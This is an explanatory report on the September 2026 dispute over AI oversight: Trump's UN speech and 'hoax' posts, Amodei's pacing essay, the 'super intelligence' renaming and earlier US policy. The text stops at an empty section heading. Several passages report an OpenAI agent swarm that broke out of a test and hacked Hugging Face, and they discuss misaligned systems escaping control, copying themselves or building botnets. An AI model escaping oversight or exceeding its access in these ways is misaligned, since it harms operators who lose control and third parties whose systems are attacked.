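# Trump's rejection of global AI control at the United Nations, September 2026

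## What happened at the United Nations in September 2026?

On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in New York that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence (AI), and he mocked warnings that AI could kill people. He had called such fears a hoax on social media eight days before the speech. Less than an hour before Trump spoke, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked the assembly for more oversight of AI, according to the Associated Press report by Borenstein (2026), *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* On 28 September Pope Leo XIV told reporters on his flight home from France that the fears Trump had dismissed are not "fake news".

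### What the United Nations can and cannot impose

Trump spoke in the general debate, a round of speeches that presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers give in New York every September, near the start of the General Assembly's yearly session. Each leader reads a statement without having to answer anyone else, and there is no motion to vote on. Trump spoke for 37 minutes and, according to Reuters' *Trump at UN* (2026), covered Iran, Ukraine, the International Criminal Court and drug cartels as well as AI.

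Each of the Assembly's 193 member states has one vote. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, the Assembly may discuss almost any international question and recommend what states should do about it. A government can ignore a recommendation without breaking the Charter. The Assembly's binding powers mostly concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and each member's share of it. The Assembly can also create advisory bodies. In 2025 it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN scientific panel), which assesses evidence for governments and makes no rules. Some recommendations lead to treaties, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and an American president needs the support of two thirds of the Senate to ratify one.

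The Security Council can give states orders, because every UN member agrees under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Its strongest powers are to order sanctions and authorise force, but it must first find that there is a threat to international peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A decision of substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

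The Council has mostly used these powers in particular crises, but it has occasionally used them to set general rules. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A binding resolution on AI is therefore conceivable, but the United States and China would each have to vote for it or abstain.

No UN body could have imposed AI controls on the United States, whatever Trump said on 22 September. His refusal does affect whether states can reach an agreement that includes the countries where the strongest AI is made. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, names the United States and China as the two leaders of the technology. Other governments could still set conditions for AI products sold in their own markets, but they would struggle to inspect what a company in California or Hangzhou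 trains and runs on its own premises.

### Frontier models and loss of control

The AI models at issue here are very large networks of adjustable numbers. A developer runs huge amounts of text, code and other data through the network, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so even the developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do and what it tends to do when nobody is steering it closely.

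A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier last year may be a cheap option now. Companies increasingly run frontier models as agents, giving them tools such as a web browser or a command line and letting them work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Several agents can work on a task together, and people in the field call a large group of them a swarm.

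Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. It differs from misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm. The cause that worries researchers most is misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers intended. Cases could range from small ones, such as an agent that escapes a test and keeps going for a few days until its operators shut it down, to very large ones, such as a system that copies itself onto machines all over the world, beyond anyone's reach. Much of the dispute in September 2026 is about how much people can infer from the small cases about the likelihood of the large ones.

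Trump changed the meaning of "superintelligence" in the middle of the dispute. Researchers use the word for a hypothetical intellect far beyond humans in nearly every domain. In his UN speech, Trump said that the US government would now use "super intelligence" as its name for artificial intelligence, Reuters reported. His term therefore covers even an airline's booking chatbot, which is nowhere near what researchers mean by superintelligence.

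### The essay that set off the dispute

The argument began when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, asked the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Amodei published the essay on Saturday 12 September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Amodei's company, Anthropic, had just resigned publicly, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and several colleagues who stayed had endorsed his post, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei attributes his change of mind to two developments of the preceding months, though the timing makes the essay look like an answer to Coxon.

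One is recursive self-improvement. AI models now do a growing share of the work of building the next models. If those models are better at that work, they speed up development of the generation after them, and the cycle continues. Amodei thinks this process accelerated drastically around the summer of 2026 and, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

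The other is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

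This became the most repeated claim of the affair. The forecast holds only if capabilities keep growing at the recent rate, developers fail to correct the behaviour that the July incident exposed, and network defenders, who have AI of their own, fall behind. Amodei calls it "my worry" and attaches no probability or calculation to it. His access to models that the public cannot see is a reason to trust his forecast, but he also has a commercial interest because he sells AI models. Press summaries tended to drop the conditions. By 28 September ABC News, in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), was reporting only that Amodei had warned of AI capable of leading such a swarm within six to twelve months. Counted from the essay, that window runs from March to September 2027.

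Amodei proposes what he calls pacing, which means slowing the improvement of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. He says this would not halt training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they have.

In the first step of Amodei's plan, every frontier company would give a team of independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He names METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, as a suitable candidate. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Without them, nobody outside a company would know whether it was pacing itself as it claimed. Anthropic committed to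 this step immediately and on its own. Nolan adds that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. They had begun work by November, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

In September, then, Anthropic took on only the inspection part of the plan by itself. A slower pace depends on the rest. Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He admits that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. He also wants the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could come first, since every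 government has an interest in it.

Amodei believes an extra year or two of research before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Researchers can now directly study how models act as agents and deceive people. He used to share an old objection to slowing AI down, that nobody would have much use for the extra time, and he thought a pause made little sense when an open letter called for one in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anybody to much effect, so he compares studying these behaviours in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

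Another objection is about motive. Amodei mentions that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an established company uses rules to protect itself from competitors. The accusation has some basis, because limits on the pace of progress would bind Anthropic's rivals too, and a company near the front loses least when everyone slows down together. Amodei presents much the same fact as a merit of the plan, because in a coordinated slowdown developers give up no commercial advantage and the United States keeps its lead. A suspicious reader could therefore take the essay for a business strategy, though this doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

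The essay demanded something of Washington that Trump was unlikely to welcome, but it did not call for a world regulator. Internationally, Amodei's plan calls for negotiation between governments, and in November he paired this with continued American controls on exporting advanced technology to China.

### The order of events

- Saturday 12 September: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
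- Monday 14 September: Trump replied on Truth Social, his social network, and called fears of AI a hoax.
- Monday 21 September: Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- Tuesday 22 September: Trump addressed the General Assembly.
- Wednesday 23 September: the date set for a Security Council session on AI and international security.
- Later that week: Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington.
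- Monday 28 September: Pope Leo XIV rejected the description of AI safety concerns as "fake news".
- Tuesday 29 September: Trump met technology chiefs at the White House.

Trump had begun answering the essay before the Monday posts. On Sunday 13 September, in Ireland, he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). Monday was the third day in a row that he had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules, Scribner (2026) wrote in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. By then, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were also asking for more government oversight, ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

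The Call for Control is a short appeal to companies, governments and UN members to keep frontier models under human direction. The President of the Republic of Finland published the text on his website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports differ slightly on how many countries supported it. Roytburg writes of more than 20, while the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries on the day of the launch. They included two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. The organisers left the list open to others. Neither the United States nor China had backed the appeal when Trump spoke.

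France arranged the Security Council session for the afternoon after the speech, and Altman and Amodei were scheduled to brief the members. The exact date of Trump's meeting with Xi is less clear. On 23 September, Roytburg wrote that the meeting was still to come and expected it to be in New York. ABC News later reported that it took place in Washington in the week before 28 September. At the meeting, the two presidents agreed to explore a notification mechanism through which each government would tell the other about AI incidents that affect national security.

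The White House meeting took place a week after the speech. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the country's technology chiefs crowded around a table with the president. They signed a voluntary AI safety accord that provides for independent audits, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

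## What did Trump say about AI, and what did he call a hoax?

Trump used the word "hoax" repeatedly on Truth Social on Monday 14 September, and again that day on the phone to a conference in Los Angeles. He doesn't seem to have used it in his UN speech, which he gave on another day, although some coverage later reported that he did.

### The AI passage of the speech

Roll Call, a Washington newspaper that keeps a database of Trump's public remarks, counted 5,230 words in the speech, only some of them about AI. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official White House transcript that day and saw that news outlets' transcriptions differed in places. Stan therefore quoted wording only if independent accounts shared it, or else named the one outlet that carried it.

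Versions of Trump's remarks differ in places, including the sentence that made the headlines. One has the words "globalist scheme to control for", which is hard to parse. Another has "globality", and a White House release has "scheme of control". The most likely explanation is that Trump misspoke, some transcribers kept the error, and the White House edited it out. The differences matter little, since nobody disputes that Trump was refusing to let an international arrangement control AI.

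It is less clear whether Trump was also rejecting regulation within the United States. "Globalist" is his usual word for people who want to move power from national governments to international bodies, and a president could reject their schemes while writing strict American rules. AFP interpreted him in this narrower way, and its report, carried by The New Indian Express as *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), says he rejected international supervision. Revell (2026), in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*, wrote more loosely of a scheme to rein in AI. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar, whom Stan cites, went furthest, concluding that Trump does not want the technology regulated at home or abroad.

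Other parts of the speech support Ulanoff's conclusion, which goes beyond the "globalist" sentence. Roytburg quotes Trump as also saying he would not "stifle growth" of something "bigger than the industrial revolution", an objection that applies to a rule from Congress as much as to one from the UN. The industrial revolution changed how most people on earth live and did a good deal of damage. Anyone who expects AI to be bigger than that has some reason to expect large harms as well as large gains, unless something about AI keeps the harms small. Trump did not address this difficulty.

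Trump then responded to people who say AI could do very great harm. According to Roytburg, he told the delegates that the same people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports similar remarks from the day before, when he also began with "the same people" and assured his audience that robots would not be attacking anybody soon.

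The comparison with climate change implies that if a group has raised a false alarm before, listeners should discount its next one. This argument works only if the climate alarm was false and largely the same people are now warning about AI. Even then, it would only reduce the weight of their testimony, not of evidence that others can check for themselves, such as a log of what an AI agent did on someone else's servers. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, treats the comparison as central to the passage, but that does not settle whether it is accurate.

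Trump refused global control of AI but promised to encourage the technology. He also said the Justice Department was keeping watch over it and that "we have to be careful". Headlines mostly left out these two remarks, though they are the nearest he came to admitting that AI could do harm. The Justice Department enforces existing laws, usually after someone has broken them. Relying on it makes sense for a president who worries about what companies might do with AI and does not want a new regulator, but it is poorly suited to preventing loss of control over an AI system, because the system's makers may have broken no law and prosecuting them afterwards would come too late.

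Trump's reason for hurrying was competition with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", he said, and he claimed a large American lead; Stan takes both the quotation and the claim from Fox News's account. This is the strongest part of Trump's case against slowing down, because a government could think AI quite dangerous and still prefer to have it first. But the argument works only against a slowdown that binds one side. Amodei called in his essay for agreements that would also cover China, as far as anyone could verify them, so Trump would have to argue that such agreements are impossible or that China would cheat.

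### Where he used the word "hoax"

Trump posted about AI six times on Truth Social on 14 September, according to AFP's count in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). It was the first working day after Amodei's essay, and stocks were falling because investors feared that companies would build fewer data centres and buy fewer chips.

Most later quotations come from a post Trump published that morning. In it he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "HOAX", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) records. He said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president with a high IQ, and that the country had one "in spades". He also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing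 bad, or potentially bad" things. Roytburg adds that in the same post Trump claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name.

Trump also attacked Amodei personally, accusing him of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", RTL Today reports. He called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

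Trump published three shorter posts later in the day, all within 20 minutes, which Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reproduces. In the first, he called AI's critics revolutionaries "for a Bad and Evil Cause" and said people would soon find out who the critics were working for. In the second, he named himself the "Hoax Buster" and described the hoax as AI consuming and destroying the world while robots march into the cities and get rid of everyone. He called this wilder than the "RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX", his name for the investigations into links between his 2016 campaign and Moscow. In the third, he again called the claim of an AI takeover a hoax and said he hoped "the Voters have seen the light".

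Trump also said this aloud when he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speakerphone, and Trump told thousands of executives, founders and investors that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over", according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026).

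Reuters and Politico nevertheless attribute the word "hoax" to the UN speech. Roytburg, who covered the speech and the posts in the same article, quotes Trump at the UN on global warming, on AI killing everyone and on growth, but attributes "hoax" only to Truth Social. *Pope rejects AI "fake news" claims after Trump calls fears a "hoax"* (Lotz, 2026) also traces the word to the post. Trump could still have repeated it in New York, and only the full text of the AI passage could settle that. More probably, reporters combined remarks made over eight days into one sentence. That would have been an easy mistake, since Trump has called climate change a hoax for years and the speech likened AI warnings to climate warnings.

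The mistake about where Trump said this matters a little, because a head of state who calls a danger a hoax before the General Assembly is telling other governments his country's position. On Truth Social, seven weeks before an election, Trump was mostly talking to Americans, and the White House later relied on that when it explained what he had meant.

### What he could have meant

In his posts, Trump clearly applies the word "hoax" to the claim that AI is going to take over the world. A hoax usually means a deception by someone who makes up a story knowing it is false. Several of the posts fit this sense, since Trump wrote of a conspiracy, traitors and hidden employers who do not have the country's interests at heart.

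People around him had been naming the alleged conspirators he left out. David Sacks, Trump's influential AI adviser and a co-host of the *All-In* podcast, speaks of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. Basu reports that in the week before the posts, Sacks and his fellow hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. A company that sells access to its own model loses customers when a rival gives a similar one away, so it may welcome safety rules that make giving models away difficult.

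Trump's question about regulation works against this theory, though. If the rules would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as he wrote, then the companies' leaders are asking for something that would hurt them badly, and a warning is normally more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. Greed could be the motive only if the rules helped the companies that ask for them, which is the charge of regulatory capture. Trump would have to choose between the two accusations. On 14 September he made one, while his allies were making something close to the other.

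A milder reading is that Trump thinks the danger is exaggerated. His posts described a lurid version of it, with marching robots and the end of everyone, whereas Amodei had written about hijacked computers and a few hundred billion dollars of damage within a year. Someone could find Trump's scenario absurd and still worry about Amodei's. ABC News reports that Trump and Huang agreed on the phone that there was excessive alarm about AI, and people use "excessive" for a reaction that is out of proportion to a real problem.

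The milder reading also fits Trump's other statements better. His claims that the president serves as a guardrail and that his administration stopped Anthropic from doing potentially bad things both imply that AI poses some danger. His remark at the UN about being careful also suggests this. Together, these statements amount to a claim that AI can be dangerous but that Trump has the danger under control, so nobody needs new rules. People can argue about that position, and it is very different from saying that somebody made the danger up. But Trump never stated it in those terms, and people who read his words in capital letters would not have guessed it.

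A White House official gave another explanation on 28 September, telling Lotz that by "hoax" Trump meant Democrats' use of concern about AI to score points weeks before the congressional midterm elections on 3 November. The comment came two weeks after the posts, on the day the Pope contradicted the president. Lotz does not name the official and added the remark to a story that Axios had already published.

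Some evidence supports this reading. Trump did mention voters, and he wrote that "these are all Radical Left Dumocrats", although it isn't clear whether "these" meant the people who warn about AI or the people behind all the supposed hoaxes on his list. He also uses the word "hoax" loosely. Basu's catalogue of things he has called hoaxes includes his two impeachments, the affordability crisis and the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Congress did impeach him twice, and the files exist, so in such cases "hoax" means something like an issue that his opponents are exaggerating to hurt him.

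Trump has made this correction before. At a rally in South Carolina on 28 February 2020, he accused Democrats of politicising the coronavirus and called it "their new hoax". The next day he said he had meant the Democrats' conduct, not the virus. That explanation matched the speech reasonably well, because he had been talking about Democrats when he used the word. In 2026, however, he applied the word to a claim about what AI will do, and repeated it in several forms over one day. The official's version may well describe what was bothering Trump, but it isn't an accurate account of what he wrote.

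Trump also blamed the wrong people. The warnings he was answering came from Amodei, Altman and Musk. Altman had met him the week before on the sidelines of the Republicans' midterm convention in Dallas, according to ABC News. Its source for the private meeting stressed that Altman regularly talks to lawmakers of both parties. Musk had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. Democrats could take up the warnings, but these men had raised them first.

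Candidates did have a reason to take up voters' worries about AI. RTL Today describes AI data centres, which use a great deal of electricity, as a major issue in the midterm campaign, and reports that more and more Americans were speaking out against them. Some of the worried voters may therefore have been more concerned about power bills than about extinction.

Politicians can exploit true warnings as readily as false ones. Even if every Democratic candidate had raised AI risk only to win votes, that would not change how large the risk is.

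### The new name

Trump told the delegates that American government documents, "and hopefully the world's", would from now on call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which he described as a "much more accurate term". Stan reports that he objected to the old name because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues chose that name in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They used "artificial" in its older sense of "made by people", but, as Trump suggested, the word can also mean "fake", as in "artificial flowers".

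The replacement term, "superintelligence," already had an established meaning. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and the definition that researchers use, most influentially in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom points out that a chess program that easily beats the world champion doesn't qualify because it can only play chess, although it does qualify under Trump's usage.

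Companies were using Bostrom's word "superintelligence" well before Trump did, and Stan treats the new name as borrowed from the AI labs. In 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever named his next company Safe Superintelligence after what it aimed to build, and Meta did the same with its Superintelligence Labs a year later.

Listeners cannot hear the space in "super intelligence", so Trump's term is easily confused with the older word "superintelligence". Roytburg wrote it as one word, as researchers do. Revell told readers that the United States would look to advance superintelligence, which in the older sense would commit the government to building something far more capable than any human being, but in Trump's sense means only that Washington likes AI. Trump's sentence about winning is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the first country to build a vastly superhuman system will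 dominate the rest, an idea that some strategists take seriously and find frightening, or that the country with the better AI industry will come out ahead.

Trump's broad use of the word "superintelligence" is worst for proposals about the most dangerous kinds of AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. They did not object to medical imaging or translation software, but anyone who reads the statement using Trump's meaning of the word will think they wanted to ban those too. There is no sign that Trump intended this. Still, using one word for everything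 from spam filters to Bostrom's hypothetical mind makes it harder to call for limits on such a mind without seeming to attack ordinary software.

A president can choose the terms his administration uses in its own documents, but he has little control over the terms others use. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines "artificial intelligence" in federal law, and only Congress can change the term there. Agencies that apply the law have to keep using that term or explain each time that "super intelligence" means the same thing. Foreign governments and the UN can ignore the new name.

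Trump signed orders for earlier renamings. On the first day of his second term he ordered officials to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America, and in September 2025 he signed an order letting the Department of Defense use "Department of War" as a second title. He announced the renaming of AI in a speech on 22 September 2026. It is unclear whether a written directive had followed by December. Without one, officials who keep writing "AI" are not disobeying an order.

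The name caught on in places close to the government. Voice of America, which the US government funds, used the abbreviation "SI" without quotation marks in a November headline. Axios had put "super intelligence" in quotation marks in a September headline.

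## Was this a new position for the United States?

Trump's refusal to accept international control of AI was established policy by September 2026. About a year earlier, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026 as something the administration had "now said many times" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). But the day before Kratsios's speech to the Council, Trump had invited the UN to help with an AI project of his own. Eighteen months before that, the United States had been leading the UN's work on AI.

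### The American resolution of 2024

In March 2024 Joe Biden's administration brought the General Assembly its first resolution on AI. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador, wanted members to adopt it by consensus, which she said could help spread the benefits of AI to countries at every level of development, according to Africanews' *Countries submit draft resolution on AI use to UN General Assembly* (2024). The Assembly adopted it on 21 March without a vote. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later said that 120 states had co-sponsored it, according to the transcript of his speech in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

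The resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but it was not binding and did not cover military uses. In December 2024, a month before Biden left office, his secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, summarised in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. Biden's government did not propose a world regulator for AI either. It used the UN to persuade other countries to accept principles that American officials had drafted, an effort in which Trump's government soon lost interest.

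### Paris and the AI Action Plan

The US position changed within weeks of Trump's return to office. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

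More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The non-binding text covered access to AI, transparency, safety, effects on jobs and international coordination, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*. Britain also declined to sign, because it thought the text said too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice. Vance, by contrast, thought governments were already regulating too much, especially in Europe. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, describe his speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

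In July 2025, under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" in its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House complained that too many efforts by the UN, the G7, the G20 and several other international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct. It also objected that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

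Under the plan, American diplomats would remain in these bodies and use their position to "vigorously advocate" for rules that favour innovation. The White House also wanted "like-minded nations" to work together, and it asked allies to match American export controls on AI chips. It therefore accepted some international control of AI, at least when the United States led the effort.

For a while the United States also went along with the UN. On 26 August 2025, the date Minkara gives, the General Assembly created the UN scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and nobody asked for a vote. The American delegate could have asked for one. At the same meeting she demanded a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on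 Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### Trump's proposal on biological weapons

On 23 September 2025 Trump gave his first UN speech since returning to office. Much of it was hostile to the UN. He asked what the purpose of the organization was and called the carbon footprint "a hoax", according to UN News' *US President Trump criticizes UN, NATO and climate ‘hoax’*. But he also spent just under two of his 58 minutes on biological weapons and made a proposal about them.

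Trump blamed the Covid-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" and announced that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. The effort would use a new AI system to check compliance, one "that everyone can trust", and he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role". He then said "it" could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous, apparently meaning AI in general. *A very thin gruel, indeed* reproduces the passage on The Trench, a blog by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years.

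The convention has been in force since 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but its members have never agreed on how to check compliance. The United States rejected a draft protocol for this in 2001 and had been wary of the subject ever since. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called Trump's declaration unexpected.

Checking is difficult because a factory that makes vaccines uses much the same equipment as one that makes anthrax. An AI system could plausibly help by comparing trade records, scientific papers and orders for synthetic DNA, and flagging inconsistencies. It couldn't examine what a government keeps out of the data, so inspectors would probably still have to visit. The members would also have to agree on who builds the system, who runs it and what happens when it flags a country.

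Trump addressed none of this, and his officials addressed little of it. The White House published no plan. When the convention's members met in Geneva in December 2025, the United States submitted no working paper and instead held a lunchtime side event on the 15th. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said there that AI could help governments fill in the forms on which they report their biological activities, spot worrying research and monitor supply chains. He said it could also "possibly support eventual verification measures". He returned to verification in his last paragraph but did not mention AI there.

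The Trench concludes that Trump never had a concrete system in mind. That is one sceptic's opinion, but the lack of any document supports it. The convention's working group had three more one-week sessions planned for 2026, and it is unclear whether the United States brought a design to any of them.

### Kratsios at the Security Council

Kratsios addressed the Security Council on 24 September 2025, the day after Trump's speech. Guterres had opened the meeting by calling for coherent global rules. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had warned that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". China's executive vice foreign minister, who spoke just before Kratsios, wanted the UN to play a central role.

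Kratsios rejected centralised control and global governance outright. He also dismissed "climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations that obstructed progress. A year later, Trump told the General Assembly that the people who had warned about global warming were now warning about AI, a comparison that Kratsios, his science adviser, had already made at the UN. Axios (2025) concluded from Kratsios's speech that if AI caused a disaster, the United States might not join any global agreement on dealing with it.

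Trump proposed using AI to enforce a biological weapons treaty, while Kratsios rejected international governance of AI itself. The two positions are compatible in principle but would have been hard to combine in practice. American, Chinese and Russian officials would all trust a verification system only if they had agreed on how to build and test it, and that agreement would be international governance of at least one AI system.

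### The vote on the scientific panel

The United States did ask for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel and objected only to a Russian member, so the United States was even more isolated than the count alone shows. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

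Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, objected that the panel went well beyond the UN's "mandate and competence" and that the UN should not be trying "to dictate" how countries govern AI. This objection is weak because the panel summarises research in a yearly report and cannot dictate anything. She also complained that the panel's members had not been selected transparently. Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel has two American members and two Chinese ones.

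Later that month Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said AI governance "must be local", because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and he accused the UN's Global Dialogue of keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". Yet the United States signed the summit's declaration, as did China, the European Union and every other G7 country. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes this as a possible sign that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation.

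That may be so, but the declaration was also easy for Washington to sign. It was mainly about spreading the use of AI, and Kratsios had come to Delhi to promote a programme for exporting American chips and models.

### The case against international control

Trump gave the General Assembly few reasons for his refusal beyond growth and the race with China. His officials had made a better case over the previous year and a half.

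International bodies are slow, and frontier models change within months. The UN took almost six months to appoint the members of its scientific panel after creating it. Where every government has to agree, one can stop the work. Russia blocked the agenda of the biological weapons meeting in December 2025, and the meeting, planned for three days, ended after one. An AI treaty negotiated this way could end up regulating models that nobody used any more. Governments could agree on broad principles once and leave the technical details to a standing agency, as they do for aviation safety, but unelected officials would then hold much of the power.

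The administration objects that Americans cannot vote out a UN agency, as they can a president or a member of Congress whose AI policy they dislike. In Delhi, Kratsios told other governments that some international efforts demanded "a sacrifice of national self-determination". Accountability to voters is a good reason to keep ordinary AI rules national, but it is a less convincing one for dangers that cross borders. An AI agent that escapes in California can do damage in Kenya, where nobody had a vote on the rules its developer followed.

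Lovelace said the United States would not give authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution. A government that controls its press and courts can also break an AI limit it has signed with less fear of exposure than a democracy would have. This is probably the administration's strongest reason, and it supports insisting on verification before signing anything, but it does little to support staying away. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and has proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and it will have more influence over both if the United States is absent. The White House seemed to understand this in July 2025, when it told its diplomats to stay and argue.

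On innovation, Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades out of fear. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks keeps developing countries out of the AI economy and protects established companies from competitors. People have made the same complaint about regulatory capture against Anthropic. The nuclear comparison supports his case less well, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against reactors, and stricter safety might have spared the industry much of that opposition. Kratsios himself told the Delhi summit that a lack of trust was one of the two main limits on AI use in America.

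Vance made the free speech argument in Paris, where he said the United States would not let its AI become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", according to Fox News (2025). Many people now get information from chatbots, so an authority that decided what chatbots may say could control much of what the world reads. Nobody should want a global body with that power. But requiring companies to test whether their agents break into other people's computers does not affect what anyone may say.

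These are strong reasons to oppose a world regulator with broad powers over AI. The administration also opposed a scientific panel on much the same grounds, but they are poor reasons to reject a panel.

### What changed in 2026

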